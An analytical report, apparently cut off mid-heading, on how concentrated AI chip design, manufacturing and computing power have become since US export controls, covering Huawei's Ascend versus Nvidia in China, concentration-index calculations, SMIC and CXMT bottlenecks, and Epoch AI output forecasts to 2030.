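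Huawei's claim to have overtaken Nvidia was more cautious than the headlines about it. 凤凰网's *华为：昇腾AI芯片中国份额已超过英伟达* (2026) put Huawei's share at 50% and Nvidia's at 8%, the same as Bernstein's forecast for 2026. In September, Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, had said only that Nvidia's share was hard to measure, but that Ascend should already be ahead on the data Huawei could collect. Xu and IDC could both be right if Huawei's data miss chips that reach China indirectly.

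IDC's figures are the best basis for a calculation because they cover shipments in a period that has ended and give separate shares for six companies. All the estimates show a large fall in Nvidia's share.

### The concentration index

Nvidia's 95% share before the controls gives a concentration index of at least

95² = 9,025,

and the remaining 5% could add no more than 25. The shares for 2025 give about 3,520. For the first half of 2026, the six named companies give

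34² + 28² + 7² + 5² + 4² + 3² ≈ 2,040.

The other 19% would add 361 if one company had all of it, so the index must lie between about 2,040 and 2,400. It is probably near the lower end, because Moore Threads and several other companies share that 19%.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration. By this measure, China went from 1.1 suppliers before the controls to between four and five in 2026. This is a large change, but the market is still highly concentrated under the 2023 American merger guidelines, which set the threshold at an index of 1,800.

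The market is far less concentrated than in 2022, whether or not IDC's uncertain count of 678,000 Nvidia chips is included. If Huang's "zero" were right and those chips were dropped, Huawei would have 43% of the remainder, and the named companies would give an index of about 2,060. The unnamed companies could raise it to 2,900 at most.

The index may rise. A fall in Nvidia's share lowers it only if the lost business is spread among several other companies. If Huawei takes half of the market, as Bernstein forecasts, its share alone will add 2,500 points to the index, more than all six named companies together add in IDC's figures.

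### Weighting the chips by computing power

ChinaTalk's estimates make it possible to count computing power as well as units, because they convert each Chinese designer's cumulative sales into H100-equivalents.

| Designer | Chips sold to date | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (Ascend 910B and 910C) | 1,250,000 | 701,000 | 0.56 |
| T-Head | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
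| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Kunlunxin | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0.19 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 | 0.18 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 | 0.24 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,750 | 0.15 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 | 0.19 |

Huawei has sold about half of the chips from Chinese designers but provides 77.5% of their computing power, or 701,000 of 904,000 H100 equivalents. Most of the smaller companies' chips are at most a fifth as fast as an H100, while Huawei's 910C is 0.77 times as fast. The concentration index among Chinese designers is therefore about 3,200 when measured in units and 6,100 when measured in computing power.

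These figures leave out Nvidia, so they show how much Chinese chip design depends on Huawei, not how much Chinese buyers depend on any one company. Adding ChinaTalk's estimates for legal imports and smuggled chips gives about 1.82 million H100e inside China. If all the smuggled chips are Nvidia's, Nvidia accounts for 49% of that computing power and Huawei for 39%, and the index is about 3,900. Chinese companies also rent roughly another million H100e abroad. If all of that is Nvidia's too, its share rises to 67% and the index to about 5,200.

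So the computing power that Chinese companies could use in spring 2026 was divided as if it came from about two equal suppliers, up from barely more than one before the controls. This result depends on very uncertain estimates of smuggling and rental. It also uses totals accumulated since 2020, which respond slowly to recent sales. ChinaTalk's counts stop in mid-2025 for some of the smaller designers and leave out Huawei's newer Ascend 950, whose rapid sales would tend to raise Huawei's share at Nvidia's expense.

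The effect on the world market is much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

### The smaller designers

Among the chipmakers that trail Huawei, T-Head and Kunlunxin belong to internet companies, Alibaba and Baidu respectively, that had a use for the chips before anyone else bought them. Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads, Enflame, MetaX, Biren and Iluvatar have no such parent and must find outside customers.

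Alibaba's T-Head is the largest of them. The company's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in March 2026 that T-Head's chip revenue had reached an annual rate of around 10 billion yuan, or about $1.5 billion. Alibaba reports more than 650 outside customers for T-Head's Zhenwu M890 chip and plans to mass-produce a successor, the V900, in early 2027. It now combines T-Head's reported revenue with that of its much larger cloud business, so outsiders can't easily track the chip sales.

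Baidu first tested Kunlunxin's P800 chip on its own services, where it now handles most of the work of running AI models. Kunlunxin then sold to outside customers, winning 70% of two contracts and all of a third in a large purchase by the state-owned operator China Mobile. Baidu is preparing to list Kunlunxin separately, at a reported valuation of around $50 billion. Baidu itself was worth about $36 billion at the time of the report.

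Moore Threads, which makes GPUs, is much smaller. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was 1.736 billion yuan ($257 million), up 147% from a year earlier and already more than in all of 2025 (Chi, 2026, *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue*). The company still made a small loss, after spending 769 million yuan on research and development.

A new chip company can depend heavily on one customer. Tencent provided 84% of Enflame's revenue in 2025 and is also its largest shareholder, with about 20%. In July 2026, Tencent introduced the second generation of its own chip, Zixiao, and it plans to install 100,000 by the end of the year. If the chip works well, Tencent could order less from Enflame. ByteDance reportedly has more than a thousand people working on chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly designing an inference chip.

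This group adds variety, but much of it consists of companies supplying themselves or a single large shareholder, so an independent developer may not be able to choose freely among a dozen designers. The large internet companies also keep buying from Huawei. Alibaba and Tencent together reserved more than 450,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips, according to reports cited by 虎嗅网. That is more than three times the number of chips T-Head shipped in the first half of 2026.

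### CUDA, CANN and the work of changing chips

A buyer who switches to another designer's chips also has to change software. AI developers mostly write in Python with PyTorch, a framework that turns a model into a long series of operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Each operation needs a kernel, a small program written for a particular kind of chip. A badly written kernel can leave most of the chip idle, waiting for data.

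CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing and running these kernels. It includes a programming language, a compiler that translates code into instructions for the chip, and large libraries of ready-made kernels that Nvidia has been improving since 2007. Related software moves data between chips when thousands of them work on one model. PyTorch calls this software in the background, so many developers rely on CUDA without writing any CUDA code themselves.

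CANN is Huawei's counterpart for the Ascend. It has its own kernel language and libraries, and an adapter connects it to PyTorch. Huawei also offers a framework of its own, MindSpore. The work of moving, or porting, a model from Nvidia to Ascend depends on how unusual the model is:

1. The developer points the PyTorch program at the Ascend chip. Common operations then run on Huawei's kernels with few changes to the code.
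2. Any operation for which Huawei has no kernel needs a new one. Leading developers write many special kernels in CUDA to save time or memory, and these can't simply be translated. An Ascend has separate units for different kinds of arithmetic, and the programmer has to plan how data moves between them.
3. The developer checks that the new version gives the same answers. Chips round numbers differently and support different number formats. DeepSeek published its V3 model in an 8-bit floating-point format that Huawei's 910 series does not support, so users had to convert it first.
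4. Engineers then adjust the kernels, and the division of work among the chips, until the model runs fast enough to be worth using.

Switching to a different kind of chip is easier for running a finished model than for training one. To answer a user's question, a group of chips passes data through the model in one direction. Training also requires sending corrections back through the model and keeping thousands of chips synchronized for weeks. Small numerical errors can build up over that time, and one failed chip can stop the whole run.

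The software barrier may be getting lower. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip division HiSilicon, said in 2026 that PyTorch and CUDA had been Ascend's greatest obstacle two years earlier, but that leading laboratories now depended on CUDA much less. Liao attributed this partly to the spread of new compiler languages, which let a programmer describe a kernel in more general terms and have the compiler produce code for different chips. Huawei is also making CANN open source, and in late September 2026 DeepSeek published free software components for Ascend. Liao has an interest in saying that the barrier has fallen, but DeepSeek would gain little from writing software for chips it did not expect people to use.

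More chip designers also mean more software to maintain. Moore Threads has its own platform, MUSA, which it claims has 800,000 developers, and other companies have theirs. A developer with limited time will port a model first to the chip with the most users, which in China is usually Huawei's. Unless the new compilers make porting nearly automatic, software could push the Chinese market back towards one dominant designer, as it did with Nvidia.

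### Which models train on Chinese chips, and which only run on them?

Huawei said in September 2026 that developers had trained more than 40 models from scratch on Ascend and CANN. The number doesn't show how large or capable the models are, but a few are well documented. Huawei trained its Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and reported results comparable with those of DeepSeek's R1. The Chinese company Zhipu trained GLM-Image, an image generator released in January 2026, entirely on Ascend chips. These cases show that large-scale training on Chinese hardware is possible, but Huawei had unusual advantages with Pangu because its engineers had also designed the chips and written CANN.

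DeepSeek's experience is more typical of a company that could choose its chips. It trained V3, the basis of R1, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, which it could buy legally until October 2023. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had then tried to train a successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers on site. After repeated technical problems, it went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascends for inference. When it released V3.2-Exp in September 2025, Huawei and Cambricon had software ready to run the model on their chips.

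Most developers publish less about their hardware than Huawei and DeepSeek do. Some have reason to keep quiet about using Nvidia chips, because they got them through doubtful channels or because Beijing wants them to use domestic ones. Any list of models trained on Chinese chips is therefore probably incomplete, and a company's silence is not evidence of which chips it uses.

Chinese chips have generally done better at running models than at training them. Tom's Hardware reports that real competition with Nvidia is emerging in inference, while Chinese training chips "don't measure up". Li (2026) drew the same distinction in July in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. After DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance approached Huawei about new orders for Ascend chips, presumably to run the model.

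Inference is a large enough market to support several chip designers. The consultancy Deloitte expects it to make up about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026. A company that runs the same model millions of times can also afford to tailor a chip and its software to that model, which makes the flexibility of Nvidia's chips less valuable.

Huawei is trying to win more of the training market. Its 950PR chip, designed for inference, is already on sale. Huawei expects large-scale deliveries of systems with the 950DT, the training version, around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It is also testing a system of 256,000 chips. Liao said Huawei chose that size so that six or seven leading Chinese laboratories could train models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years.

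### How well do the chips perform?

Most comparisons rely on the speeds that manufacturers publish. Epoch AI notes that, by this measure, the Ascend 910B has about a third of an H100's computing speed. A February 2026 study by the bank MUFG, which Tom's Hardware cites, placed the 910C close to the H100 and far above the H20 in computing speed. Both Nvidia chips have faster memory than the 910C, which helps with inference.

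Published measurements are scarcer and come mainly from companies with a stake in the result. In 2025 Huawei reported that each 910C in a system of 384 produced about 1,940 tokens (words or parts of words) a second when running DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek had earlier reported an average of about 1,850 a second for each H800 in its own service. These figures suggest the chips are roughly equal at this task, but the comparison probably overstates the 910C's relative performance, because Huawei's figure came from a controlled test and DeepSeek's from a service with real users.

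Huawei reported that training Pangu Ultra MoE used 30% of its Ascend chips' theoretical arithmetic speed. Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s in 2024. Pangu's more complicated design is harder to run efficiently, so the Ascend chips don't account for all of the difference.

ChinaTalk considers the quality of Huawei's chips and software an open question until ClusterMAX, an independent rating of AI computing services, covers them. If the chips fall short of their published speeds, the H100-equivalent figures overstate Chinese designers' share of computing power, and Nvidia's position is stronger than an index of 3,900 or 5,200 implies.

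Huawei prefers to compare whole systems. Xu acknowledged that the manufacturing technology available to Huawei holds back a single Ascend chip, but said the company leads the world in joining large numbers of chips into one computer. Huawei has installed more than 1,000 such systems using the 910C. 虎嗅网 observes that selling hundreds of chips as a package also lets Huawei avoid a chip-by-chip comparison with Nvidia. The speed of the whole system is arguably the more useful figure for a customer with enough space and electricity, but it doesn't help a buyer who needs only a few chips.

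Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until 2030. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is about to enter the South Korean market, where it will have to compete with Nvidia, with systems of 8,192 Ascend 950 chips.

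## Has chip manufacturing become less concentrated?

Chip manufacturing has become less concentrated, but not nearly as much as chip design. China's AI chip designers mostly depend on one foundry, SMIC, for their processors, and increasingly on one company, CXMT, for their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited output as a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than the designers' abilities.

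The concentration index puts a number on the difference. IDC's figures for China in the first half of 2026 give an index of 2,040 to 2,400 if each designer counts as a separate supplier. Counting foundries gives a very different result. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, which had 34% of the market. If SMIC made all the rest, the index would be

34² + 66² ≈ 5,500.

Some Chinese chips contain TSMC dies, but that could not lower the concentration index much, because the index cannot fall below 5,000 in a market with two suppliers. Before the controls, TSMC made at least the 95% of chips that Nvidia supplied, so the index was above 9,000. Chinese buyers have therefore gone from the equivalent of about one foundry to slightly fewer than two.

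### The four stages of production

A foundry builds the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, using many tools, including lithography machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. A memory maker produces the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging company then mounts the logic dies and memory side by side on an interposer, a base full of fine wiring.

| Stage | Suppliers for Nvidia's chips | Suppliers for Chinese designers |
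|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML of the Netherlands | ASML's older models, with Chinese machines in testing |
| Logic dies | TSMC | SMIC, plus TSMC dies that Huawei obtained through a front company |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | A stockpile of Korean memory, smuggled memory, CXMT and XMC |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu |

### Lithography and other factory tools

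Only ASML sells machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and China cannot buy them. SMIC uses ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which cannot print the finest lines in one pass because their light has a longer wavelength. SMIC therefore splits a pattern into as many as four exposures, a technique called multipatterning. The extra steps slow production, raise its cost and add chances for defects.

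SMIC's best mass-production process, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. A teardown of a Huawei phone processor found continued progress in density but a large gap in efficiency, Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts Chinese logic manufacturing three to five years behind TSMC.

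China can still expand production with the machines it has. *Innovation under Pressure* estimates that SMIC owns enough ASML equipment to process about 70,000 advanced wafers a month at two Shanghai plants. Replacing that equipment would be much harder. The Chinese company SMEE delivered its first machine for 28-nanometre chips to SMIC in the summer of 2025, about three years late. SMIC is also testing a machine from Yuliangsheng, which is half-owned by SiCarrier, a toolmaker close to Huawei.

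A Chinese team has reportedly built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine that generates the required light. A working machine also needs extremely precise mirrors, clean patterns to copy from, and control systems that keep everything aligned. *Innovation under Pressure* cites a Reuters report that put usable production no earlier than 2030. The paper also describes a best case of limited output in 2027, which it calls speculative. CEIAS thinks the prototypes are most likely far from reliable.

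Chinese companies have advanced further in other tools. AMEC, which makes machines that etch patterns into silicon, had more than 5,000 etching chambers in use by the end of 2024. Naura has about 3,000 and also sells machines that deposit thin films. YMTC, which makes storage memory, used to have American and Japanese suppliers compete for its business but now relies on these two companies.

These sales partly reflect official pressure. Since late 2025, Chinese officials have typically rejected plans for new factory capacity that use less than 50% domestic tools, though they allow more leeway for advanced chips, according to industry sources cited in *Innovation under Pressure*. The sales therefore don't prove that Chinese tools are as good as foreign ones, but they give the toolmakers experience in active factories.

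### SMIC and Huawei's own factories

SMIC is China's only foundry for 7-nanometre-class chips, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. It used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect "fairer pricing", meaning higher prices. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*, reports that revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, 90.8% of it from China. These figures include many simpler products, and SMIC's co-chief executive attributed the unexpectedly strong quarter to AI-related power, memory and controller chips, so the record revenue is weak evidence about SMIC's output of AI processors.

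SMIC also has to divide its advanced capacity. *Innovation under Pressure* reports that China's central government pressed SMIC to give most of it to Huawei, which uses part of its share for phone processors. Biren, MetaX, Enflame and Moore Threads compete for much smaller amounts. The US government has put these four companies on the Entity List, so they cannot use TSMC and have fewer factories to choose from.

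Huawei is building its own plants in Shenzhen and Dongguan. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The study cites reports that these plants could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. *Innovation under Pressure* more cautiously forecasts yield problems at the plants even at 14 nanometres, with limited 7-nanometre production beginning late in the year.

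If Huawei succeeds, China will have a second advanced chip manufacturer, and SMIC will have more capacity for other customers. But Huawei is also the country's largest AI chip designer, so competitors might be reluctant to send their designs to its new factories, or might have to wait behind Huawei's own orders.

### Why Huawei's new dies are smaller

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. A large die is more likely than a small one to contain a defect. If defects fall at random and a single one ruins a die, the yield is

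Y = exp(−A × D),

where A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre.

Huawei's Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. The newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². SMIC does not publish its defect density, but an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre gives

- for 665 mm²: exp(−6.65 × 0.2) ≈ 26%
- for 400 mm²: exp(−4.00 × 0.2) ≈ 45%

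A wafer also fits about 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies. Together, the two effects give about 2.8 times as many working dies per wafer. Each chip is slower, at roughly 0.5 H100e compared with 0.77 for the 910C, but the wafer still provides about 1.8 times as much computing power.

The advantage grows if SMIC's factories produce more defects than assumed. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, the yields fall to 18% and 35%, and the wafer provides 3.3 times as many working dies. The formula may underestimate both yields, because a designer can sometimes switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

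Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the change because of yield. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* describes the same approach as a way for Chinese companies to get reasonable yields at large volumes. The approach makes packaging more important, because a designer needs to join more pieces of silicon to make a powerful chip.

### The dies that came from TSMC

For much of 2024 and 2025, Huawei had dies made by TSMC and did not have to rely on SMIC's yields. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC in 2024 through Sophgo. Epoch AI describes Sophgo as a shell company, although Sophgo also designs chips. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei, enough for up to 1.45 million 910Cs.

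A teardown found TSMC logic dies and Samsung or SK Hynix memory in Huawei's 910C. Huawei's rise as a chip designer therefore added less Chinese manufacturing than its sales suggest. Some buyers who switched from Nvidia to Huawei still got processors made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up its TSMC dies within nine months. They also believed that Huawei was still using shell companies to get network switches and server processors made at TSMC. If so, Huawei was saving SMIC's capacity for AI chips. The January 2025 foundry rule makes such orders harder, but Patel and colleagues thought its checks were insufficient.

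### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is difficult to make because the manufacturer has to thin memory dies, run connections vertically through them and stack eight or more. One bad layer can ruin the stack. For example, if each layer had a hypothetical 95% chance of surviving the process, an eight-layer stack would work 66% of the time and a twelve-layer stack 54%.

Chinese designers relied on Korean HBM until the December 2024 controls, and they had time to stockpile it. BIS announced the controls on 2 December but did not require full compliance until the end of the month. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in between. They put China's total foreign supply at 13 million stacks.

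CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, is trying to replace these imports. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a type of memory that Nvidia used in its H200. In late October, Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that the company planned to start production even though as few as 20% of its chips were usable. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) puts the usable share at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT would therefore have to make two to four times as many chips as SK Hynix for the same usable output.

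Companies do not normally start production at such yields, so CXMT's decision to do so suggests that its customers badly need the memory. Production also gives its engineers a chance to find the faults. CXMT also has money to expand. *Innovation under Pressure* reports that it planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on the Shanghai stock exchange and open an HBM packaging plant in the city by late 2026.

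XMC, a smaller Chinese company, is also beginning to make HBM, and YMTC plans to enter the wider market for working memory. The world could eventually have several more HBM suppliers than the three that dominate today. For now, though, the restrictions have left Chinese designers with fewer reliable suppliers than they had in 2024.

### Packaging

Packaging is China's strongest stage. Chinese companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have spent decades packaging chips for foreign customers. Many of the machines for advanced packaging also fall outside the export controls. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch maker of machines that bond dies together, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI.

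Experience with ordinary packages does not guarantee success with AI chips. A large package may contain several logic dies and eight stacks of memory, and a mistake near the end of packaging can waste all of them. Chinese packagers will also have to handle bigger packages if Huawei cannot get denser logic dies.

### Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output

Epoch AI made the most detailed public estimate of how these limits affect Huawei. Its researchers estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each source, matched the memory to the Ascend chips that could use it, and converted the chip count into H100e.

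The calculation for stockpiled memory shows the method:

1. Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million HBM stacks before the controls. Epoch AI assumes that 80%, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei.
2. Huawei used about 7.6 million of them in chips it made in late 2024 and 2025, including those lost in packaging.
3. The remaining 2.8 million, at eight stacks per 910C and an 80% packaging yield, are enough for 280,000 chips.
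4. Smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpile in 2025, leaving Huawei enough for another 150,000 chips.

That gives 430,000 910Cs in 2026. The other chips are two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950PR handles the first stage of answering a request, processing the user's text. This stage depends relatively little on memory speed, so Huawei can use slower memory, probably similar to the kind in phones. The 950DT generates the answer and needs HBM.

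| Chip | Memory source | Chips in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled Korean HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | about 880,000 |

The last column uses the 0.5 and 0.77 conversion rates given earlier, so its rows add up to slightly less than Epoch AI's total. By the same method, Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei's output is therefore under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the researchers' range.

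In this estimate, only 16% of Huawei's chips use Chinese HBM. Two-thirds of the chips could contain Chinese memory of some kind, but most of these are 950PRs, whose memory is less than half as fast as the 950DT's. Once Huawei uses up its stockpile of foreign HBM, it will have to replace enough for 430,000 chips to keep production steady.

The total of 1.5 million matches what Huawei itself expects, according to the Wall Street Journal. Reaching it would take a stronger second half of the year, because IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips shipped to Chinese data centres in the first six months. That would leave about 930,000 for the last six, although production and shipments need not match exactly.

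Some of the inputs are also uncertain. Epoch AI inferred the amount of smuggled memory from unusual increases in two distributors' revenue, and calls the result highly speculative. For domestic HBM, it treated forecasts of CXMT's capacity as year-end figures and allowed five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip. Together, these timing assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's output from domestic HBM by three-quarters.

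### The forecast to 2030

Epoch AI also estimated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It expects CXMT to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. In this estimate, Huawei's share of that supply falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese designers expand.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, using only Chinese HBM | about 0.12 million H100e | about 1 million H100e |
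| Nvidia | 23 million H100e | nearly 100 million H100e |
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Nvidia's total advantage | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

The total advantage is the product of the two rows above it. China's memory shortage eases considerably by 2028, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, which offsets much of the gain. Huawei does somewhat better when output is measured by memory speed instead of arithmetic, reaching 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

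More smuggling would help Huawei but wouldn't make it an equal competitor to Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in more than $40 billion worth of HBM in 2028, ten times as much as Chinese companies supplied to it, its output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's.

The researchers made a rougher calculation for 2030, using an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production. If China could start two million memory wafers a month and used 30% of them for high-bandwidth memory, Huawei might produce chips with the computing power of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100s. That would be up to 20 times Huawei's 2026 output, but only 12% to 18% of the researchers' estimate for Nvidia in 2028.

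### How much could SMIC make with enough memory?

Patel and colleagues gave a much higher figure for what Chinese logic factories could support. They estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They thought Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM.

This does not contradict Epoch AI's main conclusion, because Patel and colleagues also consider HBM the bottleneck. With Chinese HBM alone, they expected Huawei to make only 250,000 to 300,000 chips. The estimates for 2026 differ mainly in the memory they assume:

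| Estimate | Memory available to Huawei | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, expected | About two million CXMT stacks, with foreign HBM exhausted | 250,000 to 300,000 |
| Epoch AI, central estimate | Chinese HBM, remaining foreign stock, smuggled HBM and slower memory | 1.5 million |
| Patel and colleagues, hypothetical | Enough HBM for every logic die | More than 5 million |

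If IDC's count is even roughly right, the lowest forecast of total production was too low, since Huawei shipped about twice that many chips in just six months. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference, but Huawei designed a chip for the part of inference where slower memory matters least. The prediction about domestic HBM has held up better, because Epoch AI's later estimate of 240,000 chips is close to it.

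The figure of five million also depends on yield. *Innovation under Pressure* reports that a wafer holds roughly 60 Ascend dies and that fewer than ten of them work. If SMIC gave Huawei 20,000 wafers a month for 910Cs and nine dies on each worked, Huawei would get about 2.2 million working dies a year, enough for 1.1 million chips at two dies each. At the 26% yield in the earlier example, it could make nearly 1.9 million. SMIC would need to improve its yields or devote far more wafers to Ascend to reach five million.

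Liang and Li suggest that logic capacity may already limit smaller chip designers more than memory does. Huawei gets most of SMIC's advanced wafers and can run short of memory first, but a company with a small allocation may run short of processors before memory.

### Huawei's roadmap and LogicFolding

Huawei itself plans for faster progress. In 2025 it announced three new series of Ascend chips for the following three years, the 950, 960 and 970. In September 2026 it brought the 960DT forward by nine months, to the first quarter of 2027 (Cooter, 2026, *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*). Huawei plans a new generation every year until 2029, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

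Before the new date was announced, Epoch AI forecast that Nvidia's lead over Huawei in peak speed per chip would reach about 17.5 to 1 in 2027. That ratio matches a comparison of Nvidia's Rubin, at 35 petaflops, with the Ascend 950, at 2 petaflops. If the 960DT arrives early and doubles the 950's speed as planned, the ratio will be about 9 to 1. However, an earlier launch does not by itself give Huawei more memory, so it may do little to raise total production.

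Huawei has not published production targets that would show how much memory it expects to get. Its specifications do imply large improvements in memory quality, with speed planned to rise from 4 terabytes a second in the 950DT to 14.4 in the 970, due in late 2028. Epoch AI infers that Huawei expects its suppliers to move beyond HBM3E by then, though CXMT is only starting to produce HBM3E. Huawei acknowledged in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

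Huawei is working on LogicFolding, a way of stacking logic dies vertically. Its engineers divide a circuit between two layers and join the layers through densely packed copper contacts. This fits more transistors into the same footprint and shortens some of the wires between them, without shrinking the transistors. Huawei hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

Chip manufacturing is starting to become less concentrated, beginning with phone chips. Huawei reports that its folded 2026 phone processor is 54% denser than its predecessor. It also reports that the processor uses 41% less power at one voltage or reaches a 13% higher peak clock speed at another, so it does not achieve both gains at the same time.

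AI chips will be much harder to stack than phone processors, which give off perhaps 10 watts of heat, compared with hundreds for an Ascend. Phone dies are also smaller, so a larger share of them work. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, so two random dies both work about half the time. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² AI dies work, and both dies in a random pair work about 1% of the time. Testing dies before joining them would avoid many of these failures, but Huawei would still lose most of the large dies.

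The first Ascend chip to use Huawei's LogicFolding technique is due in 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack its own logic dies in 2028, using TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process. Huawei's technique could therefore help SMIC's customers get around the lack of EUV machines without catching up with TSMC's customers.

### New factories outside China

Chipmakers are building advanced factories in the United States and Japan. TSMC began volume production at its first Arizona plant in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Blackwell AI chips made there. Samsung is building an advanced plant in Texas, and Intel has begun making chips with its newest process in Arizona. In Japan, TSMC makes less advanced chips in Kumamoto, and a new company, Rapidus, plans to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido from 2027.

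The October 2022 chip controls probably did not prompt these projects, because the projects came first. TSMC announced its Arizona plant in May 2020. Intel announced its new Arizona factories in March 2021, and later that year Samsung announced its Texas plant and TSMC its Kumamoto plant. Rapidus was founded in August 2022. The controls also give a company little direct reason to build in Arizona, since they restrict sales to China wherever the chips are made.

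Concern about Taiwan is a better explanation. A Chinese blockade or invasion could cut off most of the world's advanced processors, and governments had already seen how costly an interruption could be during the chip shortage of 2020 and 2021. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said in 2022 that the company had chosen to build in Arizona at the US government's urging.

Subsidies then made the projects cheaper and probably larger. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, plus a 25% tax credit for investment. The Commerce Department awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion for Arizona, where the company planned at the time to invest about $65 billion. Japan offered up to 476 billion yen for the first Kumamoto plant. TSMC raised its planned American investment to $165 billion in March 2025, when President Trump was threatening tariffs on imported chips and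 demand for AI chips was growing rapidly.

American policy towards China may have had some indirect influence. The US government extended its restrictions on Huawei to foreign-made chips on the same day that TSMC announced the Arizona plant, which suggests that both were part of the same wider contest over technology. Companies that accept CHIPS Act grants must limit how much they expand advanced production in China for ten years.

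Most of this construction spreads production to more places without adding a manufacturer. TSMC still makes the Nvidia chips produced in Arizona. In memory, Epoch AI expects SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new factories by 2030, so the same three companies will make much of the world's additional HBM. Samsung's Texas plant could reduce dependence on TSMC, since Tesla agreed in July 2025 to buy $16.5 billion of AI chips from it. Intel and Rapidus could do the same if they attract large AI chip designers as customers.

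## Has computing power spread to more countries and operators?

Malaysia has become a major host of AI chips since 2022, partly because Chinese companies rent chips there that they cannot legally buy. But ownership has become more concentrated, with five American companies holding a growing share of the world's AI computing power. Google has added more competition for Nvidia than any other company, including Huawei.

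### How Chinese companies rent chips abroad

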